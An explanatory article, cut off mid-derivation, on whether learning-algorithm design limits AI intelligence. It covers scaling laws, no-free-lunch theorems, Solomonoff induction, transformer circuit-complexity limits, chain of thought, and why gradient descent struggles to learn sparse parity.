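# Whether the design of learning algorithms limits how AI systems gain intelligence

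## What a learning algorithm is and what it could limit

In machine learning, a learning algorithm is the procedure that uses data or experience to change a model. People design this procedure, and running it produces the model's abilities. A learning algorithm consists of an architecture (the fixed pattern of computation), an objective (the quantity that training increases or decreases) and an update rule (how the model changes after each portion of data). Nearly all leading AI systems of the 2020s, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, use deep learning, a family of such algorithms.

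Researchers disagree about whether the design of learning algorithms limits how AI systems gain intelligence. In this dispute, "intelligence" mostly means how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them. The disagreement is easy to confuse because "limit" can mean that a system will never be able to do something, that it will learn to do it slowly, or that it will stop improving at some point. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

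### How a model learns

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, while a deep learning model learns patterns from examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Data pass through layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has an adjustable strength called a weight. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces. Training produces the edge detector by adjusting the weights, so no programmer has to write it.

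A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The loss measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when that probability is one half, and 4.6 nats when it is one per cent.

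To bring the average loss down, training uses gradient descent. Calculus yields, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write the standard rule as

θ(next) = θ(now) − η · ∇L(θ(now))

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the gradient of the loss on a small sample of the data (a batch), and η for the learning rate. Suppose a weight stands at 0.5000, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.0003. The weight moves to 0.4994, and the next batch begins. A single step size has to serve steep and flat directions alike, which is awkward, since a step long enough to make progress in a flat direction can be unstable in a steep one. Adam, a widely used optimiser (the part of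 the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), therefore rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

Developers first run this process over an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Post-training follows, and reinforcement learning is now a large part of it. The model produces whole attempts at a task, something scores them, and the update makes the successful attempts more probable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a program that checks maths answers against known solutions and runs generated code against tests, rewarding the code only if it passes all of them. The smaller model's run took 480 updates and about a million attempts. Pretraining gets an error signal from every token, whereas this kind of reward gives one score for a whole attempt, however long it was.

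Once developers release the model, its weights normally stay fixed. The model can still use information in the current session (in-context learning), but doing so doesn't change its weights.

### What designers choose and what they leave to training

Most companies keep their training recipes secret, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published nearly all of its own in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models. The report shows what people chose and what training determined. The model with a nominal 7 billion weights has 36 layers, a width of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The team used AdamW, a variant of Adam, to train it to predict the next token, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Pretraining took 1.1 million updates, each on a batch of about 20 million tokens, for a total of 21.9 trillion tokens. The team also chose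 the mix of web text, code, mathematics and other material. These choices and some further settings were the human contribution to the model's pretraining. Training set the values of its weights, which number about 9 billion when the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back are counted.

Architecture is the most discussed design choice. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dominated language work before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which most current systems use, has a mechanism called attention that lets each position draw directly on any earlier position in the input.

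Much of a recipe is educated guesswork. For three of its models, the K2 Team reused the depth and width of an earlier family, Qwen3. It set learning rates with a rule, fitted on small models, that the best rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights in use. To choose a batch size, it tried halving the batch on three small models. Training loss fell by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent, but loss on held-out text fell by only 1.1 and 0.4 per cent for two of the models and rose by 0.1 per cent for the third. The team halved the batch of its largest model anyway. That may well have been right, but a design can disappoint because of a setting that nobody had the compute to test properly.

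The learning algorithm is the architecture, objective and update rule together. The training recipe also includes all the practical choices around them, such as data mix, batch size and numerical precision. Design and data are harder to separate than people in the dispute tend to assume. For example, about 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2 Team prepared for pretraining were synthetic, generated by pipelines the team had built.

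### Six questions instead of one

"Does the design limit the system?" breaks up into at least six questions, and the answers need not agree.

1. Which assumptions does the learner start from? Many different rules fit any finite set of examples. Something has to make the learner prefer one of them, and that something is its inductive bias.
2. What can the model compute at all, under any setting of its weights?
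3. What can training find? A good setting of the weights may exist without gradient descent ever reaching it.
4. How fast does performance rise as compute and data grow?
5. Where does it level off? The ceiling of a recipe is the performance that it approaches but does not pass, however much compute it gets.
6. When does learning stop? A system with frozen weights has a different problem from one that learns too slowly.

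*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats separately which functions a network can represent efficiently, why gradient methods reach useful solutions and which ones they favour, and why the result works on new data. The separation matters because a proof that a transformer could carry out some calculation does not show that any real training run will produce one that does. A failure in today's models may also come from their training, in which case it is weak evidence about the architecture.

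### The scaling law and its floor

For questions four and five there is a simple formula. When researchers train the same recipe at several sizes, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

loss = floor + k · C^(−a)

Here C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. The second term is the reducible loss, the part of the error that more compute could remove. The coefficient k sets its size, and the exponent a sets how steeply it falls as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted this form to transformers trained on images, video and mathematics problems, and found compute exponents of roughly 0.10 to 0.19. For language they report an exponent of 0.048, from a fit without a floor.

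Suppose a training recipe has a reducible loss of 1.0 at today's budget and an exponent of a = 0.10. An improvement that makes training ten times as efficient has the same effect as using ten times the compute, so it is called a compute-equivalent gain of ten. It lowers the reducible loss to 10^(−0.10), or 0.79. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.10) = 2^10 = 1,024 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 1,024. Now suppose a better design has an exponent of 0.15 and the same starting point.

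| Compute multiplied by | Reducible loss if a = 0.10 | Reducible loss if a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A tenfold efficiency gain removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss. A better exponent makes little difference at first, but its advantage grows with compute. Neither changes the floor, so if the floor is 1.7 and total loss starts at 2.7, more compute brings the loss closer to 1.7 but never below it.

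When the training recipe is fixed, the relationship between compute and loss can be regular enough to plan by. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of its own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was highly accurate, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but it did not cover which tasks the model would be able to do.

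Part of the floor on a model's loss comes from unpredictability in the world. No predictor can achieve an expected loss below 0.69 nats per toss of a fair coin, and a text can continue in thousands of ways after the words "my name is". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the task (the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor given the same input) plus the model's avoidable error. Larger models and more data shrink only the avoidable error.

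The constant estimated by a curve fit is harder to interpret. Treating it as the entropy of the data assumes, as Henighan and colleagues acknowledge, that a transformer with unlimited data, size and compute could model the data exactly. If it could not, part of the apparent loss floor comes from the algorithm's design, and a different design would reach a lower loss. The floor also depends on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the lowest loss a model can reach on one dataset after training on another, so changing the training text can shift the constant even if the algorithm stays the same.

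A shortage of data can also look like a design limit. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives a common version of the scaling law, with one term that shrinks with model size, another that shrinks with the amount of data, and a floor that remains even when both are infinite. If the amount of data is fixed, the data term stops shrinking and the curve flattens above the true floor. Someone who looked only at compute might then blame the architecture.

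No one has observed the floor for language either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.317 nats per byte on recent text, based on the shape of a fitted curve. The lowest loss that any model in the comparison achieved was 0.334, which shows only that the floor is no higher than that.

The last 0.017 of reducible loss in text prediction may account for much of what people care about, so a gap that small doesn't show that text prediction is almost finished. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had nearly stopped falling. A floor on prediction loss is a limit on one measure for one task, and it takes further argument to show that it also limits intelligence.

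### Three views of what sets the limits

The first view is that the limits come from the design. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the present as an "age of research again, just with big computers". The news outlet Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found that such sceptics disagree about the cause. Some suspect the structure of language models, and others suspect the way developers train them. LeCun's alternative would predict a compressed, abstract description of what comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next token itself. The outlet also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. The sceptics need a task on which a new design keeps improving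 after the old one has levelled off, or at least improves faster with scale.

On the second view, compute and data set the limits, and design mostly determines how well a developer uses them. The classic statement of this view, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, draws on the history of AI. Researchers in computer chess tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 was based on massive search. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision researchers dropped hand-designed features. Sutton argues that researchers work as though compute were constant, which makes built-in knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. In his account, compute grows enormously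 over a slightly longer period, and the built-in knowledge then hinders progress.

The cases are striking, but Sutton chose them to illustrate a lesson, and the winning methods were also designed by people. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution (applying the same small filter across an image) and certain invariances, which are built-in assumptions. In the essay, Sutton argues for general methods that keep improving as compute grows, especially search and learning. His argument does not support the idea that any algorithm will work.

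A more theoretical argument also supports the second view. Lavie and colleagues report a leading hypothesis that scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of natural data and are not a property of the learning algorithm alone. If that is right, a new architecture might lower k but leave the exponent a roughly unchanged. They add that the exponent can depend on how the network learns and how people prepare the data, and that the formula may be partly an artefact of the fitting, so the hypothesis doesn't settle much yet. The K2 Team's results include the sort of gain from design that would fit this view. Late in pretraining, a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, came within 1.2 to 3.7 points of a conventional one on four benchmarks with about a seventh as many weights active.

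Sutton's essay is the best-known argument against clever design, but he does not think it vindicates language models, whose design he considers wrong. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he grants that they use massive computation but objects that they also build in human knowledge, up to the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake them. Patel replies that imitating human text gives a model a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning to work, and he cites gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. They disagree about whether a system that starts from human text can go on to learn from experience,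 or whether that start commits its builders to relying on human text.

The third view is that design sets limits, but only temporary ones, because once AI systems can redesign their own learning algorithms, they can fix the flaws of one design in the next. This could loosen every limit that comes from the algorithm, but it would not change the entropy of the data, and testing each new design would still take compute and time.

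## Why every learner needs built-in assumptions

Since many rules fit any finite set of examples, the examples alone can't determine what a learner should predict in unseen cases. Wolpert (1996) turned this old worry about induction into a mathematical result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen inputs under the same number of possible rules. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

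### A proof with four inputs

Suppose each input is two bits, so there are four possible inputs, and a rule labels each one 0 or 1. There are 2^4 = 16 such rules. A learner has seen the labels of three inputs and must guess the fourth.

| Input | Label if the rule is "at least one 1" | Label if the rule is "exactly one 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 (seen) | 0 | 0 |
| 01 (seen) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (seen) | 1 | 1 |
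| 11 (unseen) | 1 | 0 |

Only these two of the 16 rules fit the three labels, and they give the fourth input different labels. Whether a learner guesses 0 or 1, it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. A learner that tosses a coin is right half the time under both. The same is true for each of the eight ways of labelling the three seen inputs, so every learner averages exactly 50 per cent accuracy on the unseen input over all 16 rules.

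Averaged over the rules that fit the data, a learner's guesses are still half right when more inputs are unseen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through a case with eight inputs, of which the learner has seen six. Four rules fit the six labels it has seen. Whatever the learner guesses for the other two inputs, it gets both labels right under one of the four rules, one label right under two of them and neither right under the last, which averages to half.

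Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert used the theorem to show that keeping the one that scores worst does equally well on average over all possible rules.

Nobody does this in practice, because the average gives every rule the same weight. Under that weighting, a million 1s in a row are no evidence that the next symbol will be a 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, who said that learning is impossible in a universe where every rule is equally likely. It is not very surprising that all learners perform equally well there.

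A weaker result holds without the averaging. Any algorithm that goes straight from data to predictions will fail in some situation where another algorithm succeeds. In the table, whatever the learner guesses for 11, the true rule may give the other answer, and a learner with that answer built in would be right. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias that engineering cannot remove.

Many standard algorithms take the bias as a separate input. People choose a set of candidate rules (a model, in the statistical sense), and the algorithm looks for the best rule in the set. Learning theory can guarantee that, given enough data, the algorithm does nearly as well as the best rule in the set, but it can't guarantee that the set contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that algorithms of this kind can be justified relative to a model, but that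 no model has an absolute justification.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library and later the ARC benchmarks, used the theorem in an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion would begin with an AI slightly better than people at designing AI. That AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on at great speed.

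Chollet starts from the theorem that no problem-solving algorithm outperforms random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. If intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing, nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. The mind, its senses and its surroundings would have to develop together.

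In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the theorem as the trivial statement that nobody can outperform brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign", though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the same objection at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His example is a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 0.67. The rule assumes that the coin has a fixed frequency of heads, but it doesn't assume what that frequency is.

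This modest assumption greatly reduces the loss on lopsided sequences and raises it slightly on balanced ones. If 1,000 flips all land heads, Laplace's rule has a total loss of 6.9 nats, while a learner that always predicts 50-50 has a loss of 693. If 500 land heads and 500 land tails, Laplace's rule has a total loss about 3.2 nats higher than the 50-50 learner's. The 50-50 learner still has the lower average loss over all possible sequences of 1,000 flips, because nearly all of them are close to balanced.

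Yudkowsky ranks learners by the range of worlds in which they do well. When coin flips repeat the pattern HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, whereas a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. He argues that humans likewise solve a broader problem than octopuses do, and that this is why humans can walk on the Moon.

Chollet's use of the theorem fails because the theorem averages over every possible problem, most of them patternless, while an intelligence explosion would happen in this world. If his argument ruled out one system being far more capable than another across a wide range of real problems, it would also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees, which they are. Chollet may still be right that the intelligent systems we know are specialised, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem does not support.

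Yudkowsky's reply needs a qualification too. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems were never an argument for giving all problems equal weight. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, and pointing out that the real world is not uniform does not establish which algorithm to use. For example, the coin sequence HTTHTTHTT is highly structured, but Laplace's rule gets no benefit from that structure because it ignores the order of the flips. Yudkowsky does specify that he means regularities a short program can describe. Wolpert counts a preference for short programs as one more assumption about the world. That seems right, but it does not defeat Yudkowsky's argument, which only requires the assumption to be true.

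Chollet and Yudkowsky still disagree about how much experience a general learner would need. Yudkowsky grants that it needs some to get from a broad starting point to a specific problem, but he sees no reason why this should take three decades rather than three days. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human play at Go after three days of games against itself. Go is a favourable case because a computer can generate games under the exact rules as fast as it can run. The theorem does not establish how typical Go is of other problems.

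### A universal predictor that no computer can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that assumes very little. It assumes, roughly, that some program generates the data and that shorter programs are more likely than longer ones.

Take a programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no complete program is the beginning of another. Give each program the weight 2^(−length). A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. If x is the data so far, the predictor adds up the weights of all the programs that would print it:

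M(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Each new bit eliminates the programs that would have printed something else, and the remaining programs contribute to the next prediction in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the true source is a program of K bits. The data never rule out that program, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), and the predictor's total loss never exceeds K · ln 2, or about 0.69K nats. The predictor loses at least ln 2 nats each time it gives the wrong bit the higher probability, so it can make at most K such mistakes, however long the sequence. If the source is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, even in a sequence of billions of bits.

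The choice of programming language has a limited effect on the predictor's total loss, and that effect doesn't grow with the data. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another with the help of an interpreter. If the interpreter takes c bits, a program of length L in the other language becomes one of length L + c. Its weight shrinks by a factor of 2^c, which adds at most 0.69c nats to the total loss. For an interpreter of 10,000 bits, that is about 6,900 nats, which is negligible over a trillion observations but overwhelming over a hundred. Someone could even design a language in which an absurd rule has the shortest program. The predictor therefore still has an inductive bias, and the choice of language is part of it.

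However, M(x) can't be computed, because that would require knowing, for each program, whether its output will ever begin with x. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and no algorithm can identify all of them, which is a form of the halting problem. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to calculate how close the estimate is. A time limit makes the calculation possible but not practical, because there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits alone.

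No computable predictor can take its place either. Given any computable predictor, one can write a short program that runs it and then prints the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. The predictor does badly at every step, even though the sequence has a simple description. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report related results by the philosopher Gordon Belot. For each computable predictor in his settings, another succeeds wherever the first does and in further situations as well, so no computable predictor is the best.

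A learner with almost no subject-specific limits can therefore be defined mathematically. It needs no separate module for language, chemistry or Go. It still could not predict a fair coin, and it would need enough data to overcome a bad choice of description language. A learner that runs on a real machine is limited in practice by finite data and computation, and a good design needs less of both.

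### Do neural networks favour simple rules?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real learners have something in common with Solomonoff's predictor. Without that connection, the predictor would be of little practical interest. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. It is uncomputable for much the same reason as M(x), but compressing a file gives an upper limit on the file's complexity.

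Real data are far from random by this measure. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary compression program. After they shuffled the data, the same program needed 837 megabytes. This supports the assumption that Wolpert says people make when they favour short programs, although it covers only the datasets they examined, not every problem a learner might meet.

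They then gave a small image-recognition network some tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, with each column of a table turned into a pixel. The network's convolutions assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is false of such tables. It learned to classify the data well anyway. To explain this, they used a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

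test error ≤ training error + √((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of the compressed trained network and n is the number of examples. If a network trained on 100,000 examples compresses to 1,000 bits, its test error is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error, with 99 per cent confidence. At 16 million bits, the bound is too loose to rule out any test error. The trained networks compressed well enough for the bound to account for most of their performance. This makes a vision network a surprisingly broad learner, though not necessarily the best one for tabular data.

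Results for language models were more mixed. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer arithmetic expressions to generate, and the tendency was stronger in larger versions. But GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text. To separate the effect of design from that of training, Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from GPT-2 models with random weights, and measured the length of the shortest block that could be repeated to produce each sequence.

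| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained models favour simpler sequences by a tiny margin, though with so many samples the difference is statistically beyond doubt. Nearly all of the preference for simplicity on this test came from training on text. This weakens the claim that the architecture supplies the preference, at least for language models and this crude measure of complexity.

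Goldblum and colleagues also question whether different problems need different designs. GoogLeNet, a small vision network, scored 93.8 per cent on the small image dataset CIFAR-10, while a larger vision transformer scored 72.0. On the much bigger ImageNet, the transformer scored 81.1 and GoogLeNet 69.8. A mixture of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, matched the better network on both datasets. On a third dataset, CIFAR-100, the mixture scored about three points below GoogLeNet.

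Choosing among designs takes little data. By one calculation, if someone compared 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, there would be a more than 99 per cent probability that the winner's error on those examples was within 3.4 percentage points of its error on fresh data. The main constraint on such a search is compute, because all 100 million models would have to be trained first.

Goldblum and colleagues call several of their experiments proofs of concept and accept that the pattern may not hold for all datasets and models. They also say that networks differ from Solomonoff's predictor. A short program may take a very long time to run, whereas a standard transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input. The transformer therefore can't compute many rules that are simple to write down, however strongly it favours simplicity.

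## What a network can compute and what training can find

If no setting of a network's weights performs a task, the network needs another architecture or more computation per answer. If a good setting exists but training doesn't find it, the training has to change. Two toy problems illustrate most of the theory: following five cups through a long series of swaps, and finding a hidden set of bits.

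### What fixed depth rules out

Each layer of a transformer processes all positions of a text at the same time, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the text's length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) show that if such a network must answer in one pass, straight after reading, it can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Their result assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most c · log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant.

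The class is defined by circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits, counts the 1s among them, and outputs 1 if the count is at least (or at most) some set number. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of these gates solve it at every input length, under two conditions. The number of gates may grow only as some fixed power of the input length, and the longest path from input to output may not grow at all. (There must also be a simple procedure that prints the circuit for any given length.)

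Parity, or whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰. For five bits, the first layer of gates tests for "at least 1", "at most 1", "at least 3", "at most 3" and "at least 5". The second layer combines these into "exactly 1", "exactly 3" and "exactly 5", and the third layer is a single gate that outputs 1 if any of those holds. A million bits would need about a million gates in the first layer, but the circuit would still have three layers.

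A transformer fits inside this class because attention mostly adds up numbers from many positions, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. A fixed number of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so it doesn't depend on rounding.

### Five cups and an unproved conjecture

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and a text lists swaps between pairs of positions. Swapping 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4 gives CBADE, CBEDA and finally CDEBA. The same three swaps in reverse order give EDABC. Because order matters, the final arrangement can't be found just by counting how often each swap occurs, the way a light switch's final position can be found by counting flips.

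The swaps can be combined fairly quickly in parallel. Any two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, one of 120 possible, and neighbouring rearrangements combine in the same way. A thousand swaps shrink to 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds one is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth.

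Tracking the cups is also among the hardest problems in NC¹, because every other problem in the class translates easily into swaps of five objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives five as the minimum number of objects for which this holds. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track the cups through any number of swaps, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

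The claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't follow the cups in one pass depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Complexity theorists widely believe this, but nobody has proved it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has unconditionally proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

The cup problem also takes more ordinary forms, such as Python code that keeps swapping variables or a story in which five people trade coins. Its difficulty depends partly on how it is written down. Following a chess game is as hard as tracking the cups if the text gives each move as a source square and a target square, but standard chess notation may make it easier.

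Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained small models on a version of the cups task and recorded how many layers each architecture needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, as the theorem predicts, but this was also true on a comparison task within TC⁰. This could be because transformers can't express everything in TC⁰, or because a constant-depth solution exists and training didn't find it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

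### Chain of thought as extra computation

The theorem covers a model that answers immediately. Models can also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that they read back before answering. In the cups example, a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so it is easy to work out. Every token the model writes goes back into the network at the bottom layer, so writing a thousand tokens gives the model a thousand passes in sequence.

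In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how the computational power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on the number of intermediate steps.

| Steps for n input tokens, roughly | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
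| n | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, with attention that averages evenly over the best matches and a modified form of normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would make solvable. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a transformer with such short chains can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

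With no bound on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). For any computation a computer can do, some setting of the weights would then carry it out. This takes time, because the steps have to happen one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. Looped transformers add sequential steps in another way, by sending their internal values through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can do whatever a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

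### Recurrent models and the price of parallel training

A recurrent network such as the LSTM can keep the current row of cups in its memory, and in the 2024 experiments a single recurrent layer learned the task at every length tested. However, each memory update can't start until the previous one finishes, which makes training on long texts slow.

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba were an attempt to have both advantages. They also carry a memory from token to token, but use an update simple enough to compute in parallel:

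h(next) = A · h(now) + B · x

Here h is the memory, x is the incoming token, and A and B are matrices. In S4, A is the same for every token. In Mamba, A varies by token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor. Merrill and colleagues proved that both designs stay within TC⁰, because constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both powers of a fixed matrix and long products of ordinary numbers. Although S4 and Mamba look recurrent, they needed more layers for longer sequences, just as transformers did. A variant in which the token determines the whole matrix learned the task with one layer.

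A very small design change can remove a limit of this kind. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model, multiplies its memory by a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length one that depends on the token. Suppose the memory holds the numbers 3 and 7, and k is (1, −1)/√2. If β = 1, the result is 5 and 5, so the memory no longer shows which number was where. Setting β = 2 swaps the numbers to give 7 and 3. The matrix stretches vectors in the direction of k by a factor of 1 − β, called an eigenvalue, which is negative only when β is above 1. The original design kept β between 0 and 1, so it had no negative eigenvalues. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that linear recurrent models whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues can't even compute parity at finite precision. *DeltaProduct* (2025) explains that doubling the range of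 β lets one layer follow any series of two-object swaps.

Recurrent models are instead weak at recall, because a memory of fixed size can't store a list of arbitrary length, whereas attention can look up any earlier position. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) combined recurrent and attention layers in *Olmo Hybrid*. In one task they study, a program has five variables that point to places in a long list of bits, and many of its lines swap the variables' values. The model must give the bit that the first variable points to at the end. They prove that a hybrid can solve this task at any length, while neither kind of layer can alone (for the transformer, this again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ). In their tests on small trained models, the hybrid stayed accurate as the programs grew longer, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse.

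Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. The *Olmo Hybrid* paper adds that if a network could solve every polynomial-time problem in one pass, its training could not run efficiently in parallel over long sequences, assuming another standard conjecture. A model that can be trained on trillions of tokens must therefore have some limit on what it can do in one pass. The hybrid shows that designers can still improve on the plain transformer within that constraint.

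### A rule that gradients can't see

In the second toy problem, someone secretly picks a subset of n bit positions. The label of a string is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones.

Ordinary algebra solves this easily. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and so on for the others. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

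| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ = 0 |
| 001 | 1 | s₃ = 1 |

The last equation gives s₃ = 1, the second then gives s₂ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 0, so the subset is positions 2 and 3. The general method is Gaussian elimination. Random strings sometimes repeat information, so the method needs on average about two more examples than there are bits. For 30 bits, it needs about 32 examples and a few tens of thousands of elementary operations.

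Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used the task to train a network with one hidden layer of 10n units. With the right weights, a network this wide can compute the parity of any subset of the n input bits. Learning became harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits gradient descent did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

They also proved why. Write the labels as +1 and −1, let h(x) be the label of string x and p(x) the network's output, and use the squared error as the loss. The gradient is

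∇F = average of p(x) · ∇p(x) − average of h(x) · ∇p(x)

The first term doesn't involve the labels, so anything the gradient reveals about the subset comes from the second. That term measures how strongly the labels correlate with ∇p, the sensitivity of the output to the weights. Now, the parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so they have zero correlation with each other. There are 2^n of them, and no function can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated among themselves. The squared correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most G², where G² bounds the average squared size of ∇p. For a randomly chosen subset, this gives

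variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G²/2^n

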